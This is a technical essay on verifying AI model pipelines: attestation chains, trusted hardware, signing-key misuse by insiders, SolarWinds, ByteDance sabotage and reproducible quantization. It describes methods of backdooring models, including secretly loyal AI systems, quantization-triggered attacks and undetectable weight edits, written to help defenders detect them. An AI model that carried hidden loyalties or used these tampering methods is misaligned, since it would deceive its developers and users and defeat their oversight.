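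Under SLSA's principle "Trust platforms, verify artifacts", engineers examine one platform thoroughly, and software then checks everything the platform produces. A company could instead let only the pipeline write to its storage, but SLSA argues that such settings are almost impossible to keep correct, partly because people nearly always end up on the access lists.

### A chain with a broken link

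In a chain of attestations, each step signs the digest of what it received and the digest of what it produced. Here is a chain for one model, with invented digests:

| Step | Received | Produced |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Dataset 11aa | Checkpoint 4f2c |
| Fine-tuning | Checkpoint 4f2c, dataset 72be | Checkpoint 9b07 |
| Evaluation | Checkpoint 9b07, tests 30cd | Results e315 |
| Release | Checkpoint d8a1, results e315 | Published model d8a1 |

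All four signatures are valid. Fine-tuning started from the checkpoint that training produced, and the evaluators tested the checkpoint that fine-tuning produced. But no earlier step produced or tested the published model, d8a1, so the verifier should refuse it.

The gap may exist because an intruder swapped the files or because an engineer quantized the model without recording the change. If an engineer quantized it, a signed record of the conversion from 9b07 to d8a1 would close the gap.

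A chain of attestations can also be unbroken but missing a required step. If nobody evaluates the model, the release step can take 9b07 straight from fine-tuning and every digest will still match. The verifier therefore also needs a list of required steps, such as an in-toto layout.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes checking these records at a "promotion gate" before a model enters a training, fine-tuning or deployment environment. The gate can allow a model, block it, or quarantine it if the evidence is insufficient. Quarantine makes sense for a model from a public hub, where records are often missing. A missing record is more suspicious for a developer's own checkpoint, because the developer's pipeline should have made one.

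### What trusted hardware can sign

If ordinary software makes the records, anyone who controls the computer can change that software and have it sign false records. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor, is meant to prevent this by isolating a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. The hardware computes a digest (called a measurement) of the program as it loads, then signs the measurement with a key that should never leave the chip.

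The program can add data of its own to the signed statement. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to attest evaluation results. In simplified form:

attestation = Sign(chip key, program measurement ‖ H(model) ‖ H(test code) ‖ H(test data) ‖ H(result))

The signature covers everything in the brackets, but the hardware measures only the program. The program computes the other digests, so they are correct only if the program is written correctly.

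In this design, the developer and the auditor don't have to show each other their secrets. Each checks the measurement to find out which program is running. The developer then sends the program the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test code and questions. The program runs the tests in a sandbox, so that malicious test code can't interfere with the attestation, and publishes the signed result in a transparency log. This prevents the developer from attaching the score to a different model and the auditor from reporting a different score.

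Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, compressed to four bits per weight. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave was 2.2 times as expensive as ordinary cores and about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times for the enclave against the graphics processor, but that is the ratio between ordinary cores and the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times with graphics processors that support TEEs.

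Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to fit the enclave's limited memory. A TEE can attest that it made the compressed model from the full one, and they suggest that a developer could then deploy the full model based on the compressed model's audit. This is risky because the two can perform differently. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed version on a graphics processor, though the runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

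An attested score also doesn't show how many other tests the developer ran. Whoever controls the host machine can cut the TEE's connection before the TEE publishes a bad result, and Schnabl and colleagues exclude these denial-of-service attacks from their threat model. The auditor could limit selective reporting by counting how often it sends its tests to a TEE and requiring a result each time.

### Atlas

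Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, extend attestation to the whole path from data preparation to deployment. Their framework, developed at Intel Labs, has these parts:

- **Attestation client.** It runs alongside each step of the pipeline and hashes every file that goes in or comes out. The step itself runs in a TEE. The client signs a record of the files, software and hardware with a key generated in the TEE.
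- **Transparency log.** It stores the records and a set of "golden values", the digests that verifiers should expect for models and software. The prototype uses an extended version of Sigstore's Rekor.
- **Verification service.** It confirms who signed the records and compares the files with the golden values. It then checks the hardware's evidence that the expected software ran, and follows the chain back as far as the verifier's policy requires.

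Each record in Atlas also contains the digest of the previous step's record. Suppose an administrator later signs a replacement training record for checkpoint 4f2c, leaving out an embarrassing dataset. If the chain linked only the checkpoints, the replacement would pass verification. But the fine-tuning record contains the digest of the original training record, which the replacement wouldn't match.

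Spoczynski and colleagues want to detect tampering by cloud companies, model hubs and the model's producer. They trust the operators of the log and the verification service, and they exclude physical attacks on the hardware. That exclusion is a serious limitation when a developer owns its data centre, because its staff can reach the machines. The prototype also runs the verification service inside the attestation client for ease of implementation, so the company being checked would host the verification service.

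Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training in preliminary tests that fine-tuned the small language model BERT and a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Training a frontier model takes thousands of graphics processors, but Spoczynski and colleagues leave full attestation of these processors and of training across many machines to future work.

Hardware has since improved. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an Intel processor and NVIDIA graphics processors both supply signed reports, and the links between the graphics processors are encrypted. But *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) reports that most widely available TEEs are still in central processors, and that training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical. It instead proposes keeping the model's state in the TEE, sending the heavy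 calculations to an ordinary graphics processor, and repeating a random sample of them as a check.

### Whom the verifier still has to trust

Verifiers accept a chip's signature because the chip's maker has certified the signing key. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains that Intel's scheme relies on a central attestation key, while AMD gives each device its own, but both trace back to the manufacturer's certificate authority. Anyone who extracts a chip's key can sign an attestation for a program that never ran. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracted the secret behind these keys from one generation of AMD server processors.

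Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that verifiers can choose which attestation to trust. But a single broken TEE could then leak the weights or the tests. Having a separate service check the attestations doesn't necessarily remove the dependence on the chip maker. In April 2025, Intel's *What's New* announced that the company's service could check attestations from Google Cloud machines, as a verifier independent of the cloud provider, but these machines use Intel's own TEE technology.

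A TEE runs and measures a malicious training program just as it would a legitimate one. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the program and its build scripts so that anyone could rebuild it and compare the measurement. A developer that wants to keep its training code secret could let an outside auditor make this check instead.

Updating the training program changes its measurement, so somebody has to keep the list of accepted measurements up to date. An engineer who can edit this list alone could add the measurement of a program that swaps the weights at the end of training, and the TEE would produce a valid attestation for that program. Requiring several signatures for each change to the list would make this harder.

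### Pipelines without trusted hardware

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) makes the training platform the trusted signer, acting as a neutral third party. Users submit a dataset, a model and settings. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. Users can't run their own code, because they could use it to falsify the record. So far the platform offers only a few prepared kinds of training, for classification and regression, which is far too restrictive for a frontier developer's research.

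*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applies the idea of a chain to individual training steps. A program on the trainer's machine records a fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, and one step's final fingerprint must match the next step's first. The program also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded data produce the recorded weights. If it repeats 1% of steps, it has a 1% chance of catching a single false step, but a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false steps.

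On a model with about two billion weights, this method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, are much slower. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

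The weak point of Liu and Sharma's practical system is that the checking program runs on a machine the trainer controls. They scramble the program's code and assume the trainer can't forge its behaviour or modify it undetected. A key held in a chip seems more trustworthy, at least against an attacker without physical access.

### Bad data and pipeline administrators

If someone slips poisoned examples into a dataset before an attested pipeline hashes it, every record will be correct and the model may still contain a backdoor. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks can't rule this out. But investigators who later discover the poisoned dataset can search the records for its digest to find every model trained on it.

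The pipeline's administrators may also control its identity. SLSA Level 3 keeps the signing key from people who submit jobs, but those who run the platform may be able to reach it. SLSA doesn't yet include rules for approving and logging administrators' access, though a future part of the specification may add them. It also doesn't address organizations that deliberately produce malicious software. At a developer that runs its own platform, one engineer might both submit training jobs and administer the system that signs the jobs' records. A TEE can keep the key from this engineer, but it offers little protection if the engineer also sets the accepted measurements.

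### Deployed hardware, early software

The hardware is already in commercial use. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) describes Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two technologies that protect whole virtual machines, as mature and ready for production. Microsoft and Google offer both on their clouds, and Amazon offers SEV-SNP.

The software for attesting model pipelines is much less advanced. Intel Labs labels version 0.3.0 of its command-line tool, Atlas CLI, unstable and not intended for production. The tool's TDX support covers only Ubuntu systems on certain Google Cloud machines. AIBoMGen is a proof of concept, Attestable Audits is a prototype, and Tan and colleagues have published a design without test results. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes hashing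 models on graphics processors but lists hardware attestation as a feature for future equipment.

Developers can sign early without waiting for these tools. A training job can sign its checkpoint with the existing OMS tool as soon as it has written the files, and the evaluation job can sign a record containing the same root digest. Together, these signatures would expose a swap between training and evaluation, unless the person making the swap could also change the jobs or use their signing identities.

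## What a signature proves when the approver also holds the key

A signing key is easiest to misuse when its holder also approves releases, because that person can sign an unreviewed model without anyone else's agreement.

Suppose Ana approves a company's releases and also holds its signing key. The evaluators test a checkpoint with digest 9b07, and it passes. Ana then signs a different checkpoint, d8a1, and sends it to the servers. The signature check succeeds whether she wants to plant a backdoor, has a newer checkpoint that scores better but no time to repeat the tests before a launch, or picked the wrong folder by mistake.

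### What a successful check establishes

A successful signature check shows that the files match a manifest and that someone who could use the key signed that manifest. This assumes that the hash function, signature algorithm and checking program work properly, which is usually safer to assume than anything about the people involved.

So nobody has changed the files since Ana signed them. CoSAI likewise describes the guarantee as covering the time between the producer's signature and the consumer's check. The evaluators finished before Ana signed, so the guarantee doesn't cover a swap between the evaluation and the signature.

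CoSAI also treats the producer as a single party with a single intention. Inside a company, Ana may intend to release d8a1 while everyone else intends to release 9b07. If the company's rule is that her signature means "approved", the signature on d8a1 is accurate, because she did approve it. But her colleagues assume she based her approval on the tests, and she didn't.

A written approval adds nothing if Ana writes it, because she can put d8a1 in the document as easily as in the signature. If Ben approves releases and Ana only signs them, his approval will list 9b07, and anyone who compares it with the signature can find the mismatch.

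### Strong evidence against an outsider, none against Ana

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × P(valid signature | reviewed files) / P(valid signature | other files)

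An outsider who alters the weights has to either forge a signature, which nobody knows a practical way to do, or gain use of the key. Suppose the outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining it and the reviewed files always come with a valid signature. A valid signature then favours the reviewed files over an outsider's swap by a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. For a swap by Ana, the ratio is 1 / 1 = 1, because she can sign d8a1 as easily as 9b07.

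The table shows what this means for a company that starts with a 1% suspicion of an outsider and a 1% suspicion of Ana.

| Explanation | Probability before the check | Chance of a valid signature | Probability after a successful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are the reviewed files | 98% | 100% | 98.99% |
| An outsider altered them | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Ana swapped them | 1% | 100% | 1.01% |

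The check nearly rules out a swap by an outsider, but it leaves the odds at 98 to 1 that these are the reviewed files rather than Ana's replacement. The probability that Ana swapped them rises slightly, because the other explanation for a swap is now much less likely. A longer key or a hardware device might reduce an outsider's chance of passing the check to one in 100,000, but Ana's would stay at 100%.

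Only a check that Ana might fail can provide evidence for or against her. Suppose the evaluators recorded 9b07 somewhere she shouldn't be able to edit, and she has a 2% chance of getting the record changed anyway. A match between the files and this record has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.02 = 50, which raises the odds from 98:1 to 4,900:1.

How much Ben's signature helps as a second signer depends on how carefully he checks the checkpoint. If he would sign a swapped checkpoint 90% of the time, his signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and raises the odds that the checkpoint is genuine to 109 to 1. If he computes the digest himself and would miss a swap 5% of the time, the ratio is 20 and the odds rise to 1,960 to 1.

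These percentages are invented, but Ana's ratio of one follows from her free use of the key. The ratio would be higher if something limited what she could sign, such as an automated job that she can't edit and that accepts only reviewed checkpoints.

### Five cases and five safeguards

The next table compares how safeguards handle several things Ana might do. It assumes she acts alone and that servers refuse any model that fails their check. The pin comes from a reviewer who doesn't answer to her. Under k-of-n signing, the other signers compare the files with the evaluators' digest. With pipeline attestation, a system she doesn't administer signs a record of each step from training to evaluation, and servers require the complete chain. "Detectable later" means the evidence exists, whether or not anyone looks.

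| Case | Lone signature | Logged signature | Independent reviewer's pin | k-of-n signing | Pipeline attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alters the files after signing and doesn't sign again | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Ana swaps the checkpoint between evaluation and signing | Missed | Detectable later | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Ana has the model altered during training, before review | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Prevented if files change between recorded steps; otherwise detectable later |
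| Ana signs a second, unreviewed model | Missed | Detectable later | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Ana changes the verifier's trust policy or pin | Missed | Detectable later | Detectable later | Detectable later | Detectable later |

A single signature exposes Ana's changes to the signed files only if she doesn't sign them again with her key. If she does, she has in effect signed a second model, and the check succeeds.

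Logging makes it easier to notice a second signed model than a swapped one. If a company released three models in a month and the log contains four signatures, somebody should ask about the fourth. A swap changes the digest but not the number of signatures, so a person reading the log needs to know the reviewed model's digest to detect it. Counting works less well for companies that follow CoSAI's advice to sign early, because they may sign dozens of checkpoints they never release.

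Most of the safeguards fail if someone alters the model during training, because the evaluators then test the altered model and record its digest, so every later comparison succeeds. The tests may reveal the problem, but a pin or an extra signature can't. Pipeline attestation can detect a file replaced between two recorded steps. If Ana has poisoned the training data or changed the training code, the records can help only in a later investigation.

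A change to the trust policy or pin defeats all five safeguards at the server. Kliukovkin proposes requiring teams to have cluster-wide permissions to override the checking policy for their own models, so that a careless team can't quietly weaken it. Fewer people could then make the change, but the cluster's administrators still could.

Someone could discover the change by repeating the check on another machine with an untouched copy of the policy. With a lone signature, Ana can make the repeated check succeed by signing the model with her usual key. With a logged signature, either the model would fail the repeated check or she would leave an extra entry in the log. The pin, the other signers and the pipeline's records would each expose the model too. These checks all require access to the files that the server loaded and a copy of the policy that Ana can't edit. If she restores the old settings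 and files before anyone looks, only a history of changes to the server will show what happened.

### SolarWinds and the signed backdoor

Two published accounts show how the SolarWinds intruders got a valid signature on their malicious code without needing the key. CoSAI, however, treats the incident as a key leak.

An advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) states that the attackers added a malicious file to SolarWinds' software lifecycle, and that the file was "then signed by the legitimate SolarWinds code signing certificate". That wording alone could also describe an attacker using a stolen key. But *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that supported SolarWinds' investigation, shows why the attackers didn't need one.

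The attackers had installed malware on a server that built SolarWinds' Orion product. Every second, the malware looked for a running copy of Microsoft's build tool. When it found one building Orion, it checked the hash of one source file, `InventoryManager.cs`, since replacing a different version could have caused a build error that developers would investigate. If the hash matched, the malware replaced the file with a backdoored version, waited for the build tool to compile it as usual, and then put the original back.

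CrowdStrike doesn't discuss signing, but its account fits CISA's. The backdoor was in the product before the signing stage, so the normal process would have signed it. The attackers were in much the same position as Ana, because once they controlled what went into the build, a malicious release was as likely as an honest one to get a valid signature.

SolarWinds revoked the certificate on 8 March 2021, which may have encouraged people to think its key had leaked. The company said it revoked the certificate because it had used it to sign the affected versions, and that revocation is standard practice for compromised software.

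A reviewer who read `InventoryManager.cs` before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. Someone could deceive a checkpoint's evaluators similarly by placing a harmless model in shared storage during the tests and restoring the harmful one afterwards. The evaluation program should therefore compute the digest from the files it loads, so that the recorded digest belongs to the harmless model and won't match the harmful one when they are compared later.

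### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the company later sued for 8 million yuan and a public apology. In an internal notice, ByteDance accused the intern of tampering with code out of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. The intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

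Accounts differ on what the intern allegedly attacked. In an October 2024 statement quoted by Futurism, ByteDance said the interference affected a research project, but not commercial projects or its large models. The lawsuit alleges a deliberate attack on the infrastructure for training large language models, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). Both could be true if the research project ran on that infrastructure, but neither account establishes that it did. There were also rumours that the disruption had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, but ByteDance rejected them as exaggerated.

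People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage* gives more detailed allegations that the intern altered colleagues' weights, ended their training sessions, attended the meetings where they tried to find the fault, and used an unsafe file format to put a backdoor in checkpoints. Some weight formats, including pickle, let a file run code when a program opens it. CoSAI suggests that a company's deployment policy could ban pickle no matter who signed the model.

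On OpenSSF's podcast, Maruseac mentioned interns who compromised a checkpoint that a colleague's training job then restarted from, though he didn't name a company. Signing could prevent this attack if the job signed each checkpoint as it wrote it and checked the signature before restarting, since it would then reject weights that someone had altered in between. But the job would also sign the results of any malicious code it ran, and signatures wouldn't stop someone from ending a session.

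Signing only the finished model wouldn't have helped, because the signature would have covered whatever the sabotaged training produced. People Matters reports that disruptions to training led to an internal review, which uncovered the intern's actions at ByteDance. A saboteur who left the model working normally, apart from one hidden behaviour, would have given the company much less reason to investigate.

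The concern about Ana is based on how signatures work and on analyses of what senior staff could do. Neither the ByteDance case nor the SolarWinds case involved an approver misusing a signing key.

### Senior insiders at AI developers

The most detailed of these analyses is *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought. They examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, and conclude that the greatest security threat at an AI developer comes from insiders, especially senior executives. An executive may already have the permissions needed to change a model or be able to demand them. They therefore want security measures that hold even against the most senior people in the company.

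Their main concern about altered models is what they call secret loyalties. A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. It would pursue that person's interests flexibly in many situations, unlike a backdoor that responds to a few rare inputs. If the company used it to develop its next model, the system could build the same loyalty into that model, and the loyalty might eventually spread to systems used by a government or an army.

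Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that this would be hard to do to a prominent model unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work. They expect it to become easier once an executive can have AI systems do that work. They don't say how many leaders would try. But a launch deadline could also tempt Ana to release a model that nobody has tested, so the case for protecting checkpoints from an approver doesn't depend on coups.

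They also recommend something close to pinning, advising developers to hash the weights immediately after training, save the digest in several safe places, and regularly check that the weights still match it. This would catch Ana's swap of d8a1 for 9b07, but not a secret loyalty trained into 9b07 itself at an executive's direction. Somebody would also have to review the model and record a new digest after each round of fine-tuning, and an update is a convenient time to make a hidden change.

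Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing the training stage among teams. One team might write the rules for a model's behaviour, another might write the code that turns those rules into training data, and a third might run the training. Someone on only one team would find it much harder to insert a secret loyalty. The same reasoning supports letting one team approve checkpoints and giving the signing key to another.

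They also recommend that several people review all the code, and that auditors search for hidden objectives with access to the training data. To support giving auditors this access, they cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which a team that could only query a model failed to find its hidden objective, while teams that had the training data succeeded.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they argue that the leader couldn't remove some of them alone, such as government oversight. They add that safeguards are harder to remove if they impose little burden and people understand the reasons for them. A digest stored with an outside organisation meets both conditions. The leader could stop sending new digests, but an organisation that expected one with every release would notice.

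### Accountability after the fact

Even a lone signature leaves evidence against Ana, because her key signed d8a1 and she'll have trouble explaining why. This may be enough to deter her, but only if other people can use the evidence.

| What accountability requires | Who could provide it | What Ana could do if she controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the reviewed digest | The evaluators or an outside auditor | Replace 9b07 with d8a1 in the record |
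| Access to the signature log and the deployed files | A security team or an outside monitor | Leave the entry unread, or show others only the releases they expect |
| The power to stop the model and investigate | An independent board or a regulator | Decide that the mismatch is harmless |

A company needs all of these. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone independent has the reviewed digest, a 50% chance that they compare it with the log, and a 60% chance that the right people act on what they find. If the steps are statistically independent, Ana faces consequences only 27% of the time. The least likely step in this example is checking the log, which a company could automate with a program that compares every new signature with the evaluators' list and reports mismatches to someone outside Ana's team.

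Accountability works by deterring Ana. If the prospect of exposure halves the chance that she swaps the checkpoint, the company's suspicion falls from 1% to 0.5% before it checks any signature. The signature's likelihood ratio is still one. Exposure is a weak deterrent for someone who is about to leave the company or expects to control the investigation. The executives that Davidson and colleagues worry about could well expect to control it.

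CoSAI lists accountability among the benefits of signing, but it means accountability between companies, where customers can identify careful producers and give them more business. CoSAI's penalty for false claims is a loss of trust. A company can impose that penalty on an engineer by removing the engineer's key from its trust policy, but its staff will find it harder to remove the key of the executive who appointed them.

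Ana could also dispute the evidence. A mismatch shows that her key signed a file the evaluators hadn't tested, but she could say that someone stole the key or that she chose the wrong folder. Login records and a personal hardware token would make theft less plausible, while a signing account shared with four colleagues would make it more plausible. None of this evidence can distinguish a deliberate swap from a mistake, so a company can treat any unreviewed release as a serious incident, whatever the intention.

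Even reliable evidence may come too late. CrowdStrike estimates that the attackers compiled their malware in February 2020, and the attack became public that December. A log of signatures probably wouldn't have exposed it sooner, because each infected version would have appeared as an ordinary release under the company's usual identity.

Signed records are more useful once an investigation has begun. Maruseac described loading signatures and provenance records into GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that maps how software and models depend on one another. In his example, a dataset had become too old, and GUAC would list every model that needed retraining. Investigators could search the same way for every model fine-tuned from d8a1, provided someone had recorded each step.

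### Closed weights

When a developer distributes a model's weights, outsiders can do much of this work. If the evaluators publish the digest 9b07, anyone who downloads the model can compute its digest and report a mismatch. To avoid detection, Ana would have to deceive every recipient or persuade the evaluators to publish a different digest.

With closed weights, an outsider can know the reviewed digest but has nothing to compare it with, and must rely on the developer's staff to say which model the servers are running. Ana could hash an archived copy of the reviewed checkpoint and truthfully report 9b07 as its digest while the servers run d8a1. If the developer also keeps its signature log private, outsiders can't find the entry for d8a1 either.

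Then only employees and any outsiders the developer admits can make the comparison. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing information about AI systems and safeguards with a significant number of employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. They accept that national security or trade secrets may sometimes prevent full publication. These concerns hardly apply to a digest, which reveals at most that a new checkpoint exists.

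They also recommend secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation for whistleblowers. Without these, an employee who notices that a server's files don't match the reviewed digest may have nobody to tell except Ana. Learning of a problem doesn't give outsiders the power to stop it, so Davidson and colleagues suggest contracts that let a government veto especially dangerous deployments, and regulation that requires approval for some of them.

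An investigator could still compare the deployed files with an outside copy of the digest long after a release, but only if the developer keeps every deployed checkpoint in storage that Ana can't delete from. If she has deleted d8a1, the log will still show that she signed something other than the reviewed checkpoint, but nobody can reconstruct a model from its digest to find out what it did.

To catch a swap while the model is still in use, an auditor has to compute the digest from the files on the servers, because Ana's team could report 9b07 no matter which checkpoint was running.

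## Whether the signed files are the ones that run

An auditor's comparison of digests can also fail when nobody has done anything wrong. People who run a model on their own computers usually load a compressed copy, whose bytes differ from the weights the developer signed, so the original signature contains no digest for that copy. The same problem arises when a developer tests a model and then compresses it for its own servers.

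### How a compressed copy gets its bytes

Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, usually works on small blocks of weights. For each block, the conversion program stores one number called the scale, and for each weight a small whole number called a code. Multiplying a weight's code by the scale gives the approximate weight. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.42, −0.27, 0.11 and 0.70 get the codes 4, −3, 1 and 7, so the model will run with 0.4, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.7. The conversion program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. It can also use an importance matrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text, to make errors in important weights count for more.

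Two honest people can convert the same weights and get different files, because processors don't all round in the same way. Suppose a processor that keeps two significant digits computes 1.3 × 1.7 − 2.2. The exact product is 2.21. If the processor rounds this to 2.2 before subtracting, it gets 0. If it does both operations in one step and rounds only at the end, which programmers call contraction, it gets 0.01. A difference this small can change which of two nearly equal scales the program chooses and writes to the file.

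### A census of 198 repositories

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai asked how many popular compressed models an outsider could reproduce bit for bit. They studied GGUF, a file format used by llama.cpp and ollama, which run models on ordinary computers. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two had no GGUF weights file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers.

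One study checked a single file from each of 198 repositories to see whether an outsider could obtain the source weights, the importance matrix (if the publisher had used one), the version of the conversion program, and details of the environment, including the compiler that built the program, the processor type and the rounding settings. None of the repositories disclosed everything. In ordinary software, by comparison, more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, were identical when rebuilt in tests.

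The count of zero was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no field for the environment and only the model cards could have recorded it. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release and one listed some of the build settings, but none listed the compiler, processor type or contraction setting.

In 148 repositories, only the version and environment were missing. That count includes cases where the source weights were in the base model's repository, which for a fine-tuned model holds the weights of its parent. Only 111 repositories met the source requirements if they had to supply the full-precision weights themselves.

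### Reproducing eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce compressed files from four of these repositories, all published by bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. The models belong to the Qwen family and have between 0.8 and 7 billion weights. From each repository they took one file with about four bits per weight and one with about eight. They followed the model card and used the published weights and importance matrix, and reproduced one of the eight files.

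Two settings missing from the cards explained most of the failures. One was contraction. The other was the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor. A card might give only the name of a standard four-bit recipe, although the publisher had stored some tensors more precisely. For the four-bit version of the smallest model, this is how many of its 335 tensors matched:

| Build of the conversion program | Standard recipe | Publisher's recipe |
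|---|---|---|
| ARM processor, default settings | 140 | 193 |
| ARM processor, contraction off | 260 | 335 |
| x86 processor, either setting | 260 | 335 |

With both settings right, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on ARM, the two main processor families. The file that failed on x86 came from an older release of llama.cpp, which tailors the conversion program to the machine that builds it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, but none reproduced the file. The closest matched 170 of its 339 tensors. Two more files failed on ARM because one tensor in each used different bytes to represent the same numbers.

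The header of each compressed file lists the precision of every tensor, so an outsider could read the recipe there and guess the environment. On this basis, at least three of the 198 files in the census are reproducible, and the number could be much higher. But a verifier who copies the recipe from the file also accepts whatever precision the publisher chose.

The publisher has to supply the original importance matrix file, because a recomputed matrix can't be relied on to produce the same compressed model. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text with the same release of llama.cpp, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 0.006%, but using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the compressed model.

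The publisher's recipe also reproduced all 23 compressed versions of the smallest model and both files tested from an IBM Granite model. But bartowski had converted all of these, so the trial can't show how well the method would work for the other 60 publishers.

### Missing records are not evidence of tampering

The census measured what publishers had written down, and it identified no altered models. The trial is mildly reassuring, because the weights in seven of the eight files were exactly what an honest conversion would produce. For most popular models, though, a verifier who failed to reproduce the file would learn very little, because someone might have altered the model or the publisher might have built the conversion program on a different machine.

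A verifier could try to allow for small differences. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai found that switching contraction on or off changed 0.22% of the weights, most of them very slightly. Changing a code by one typically moved a weight about 20 times as far. A statistical check could therefore detect scattered tampering once it affected 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights, depending on how much the verifier knew about the environment. At the upper end, about two million changes could go unnoticed.

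Far fewer changes can be enough if they are well chosen. In two of three attempts, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the numbers associated with a single word, and no change was large enough for the check to detect. They conclude that verifiers should rely on exact matches, which any change to the weights would break.

### Why signing the compressed copy is not enough

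A signature on a compressed copy of a model shows who released the copy, but not that it was made from the weights the developer signed. The converter is usually a third party, so the developer's signature covers only the original files and the converter's covers only the compressed ones. A converter who plants a backdoor during compression can sign the result as easily as an honest one can.

The same problem can arise inside a company. Ana could sign d8a1 and describe it as the quantized copy of 9b07. Even if a signature chain included that statement and recorded both digests correctly, her colleagues would still have only her word that it was true.

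Liu and Tsai propose that the converter instead sign a record of everything that went into the conversion:

- the digest of the source weights
- the recipe
- the importance matrix
- the environment
- the tokenizer, conversation template and other metadata

Independent parties would then repeat the conversion, check whether they got the same file, and publish signed reports of the result in a transparency log. Ordinary users could read these reports without converting anything themselves.

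This arrangement needs only one honest participant. An attacker would have to corrupt everyone who repeats the conversion, rather than just k people as in k-of-n signing. Anyone who doubts a report can check it.

It also needs a conversion that gives everyone the same result. Turning contraction off did this for all four compression types that Liu and Tsai tried with a recent release, on both platforms they tested. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with the default setting, a difference within the margin of error. A contributor proposed the change to llama.cpp in July 2026, but the proposal was still open in September. The record would still have to include the environment, because the program's version and the processor can also affect the result.

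Repeating the whole conversion makes more sense than checking a random sample of blocks. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If someone has altered 100 blocks, a verifier has to check about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If only one block has changed, the verifier has to check 95% of all the blocks for the same chance. Even to check a sample, the verifier has to download all 14 gigabytes of source weights to confirm their digest.

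### An honest conversion of bad weights

If the source weights contain a backdoor, a correct conversion can carry it into the compressed copy, and everyone who repeats the conversion will report a match. Likewise, the record identifies the importance matrix file the converter used but can't show that it was harmless.

*Mind the Gap*, by Egashira, Staab and colleagues, presents an attack on GGUF in which a model's malicious behaviour stays hidden in full precision and appears after quantization. Evaluators who tested only the full-precision model could approve it in good faith, and users would then get a malicious model even though every signature was valid and every digest matched. Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a model with half a billion weights and didn't get a working attack, but one preliminary run on such a small model isn't much reassurance.

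### A draft standard with error limits

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record that relies on error limits rather than exact recomputation. It is the draft mentioned earlier, which Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops technical standards for the internet. Individuals can submit such drafts, and the IETF has not adopted this one. The first version is dated 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October, and Sharif issued a second in August. The details here come from the first version, which, like all IETF drafts, carries a notice to cite it only as "work in progress".

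In this design, the conversion record contains the digest and signature of the source weights, the digest of the compressed file, the compression method, and the name and digest of the conversion program. For each layer, it also lists digests before and after conversion, the largest error in any weight, and the mean squared error.

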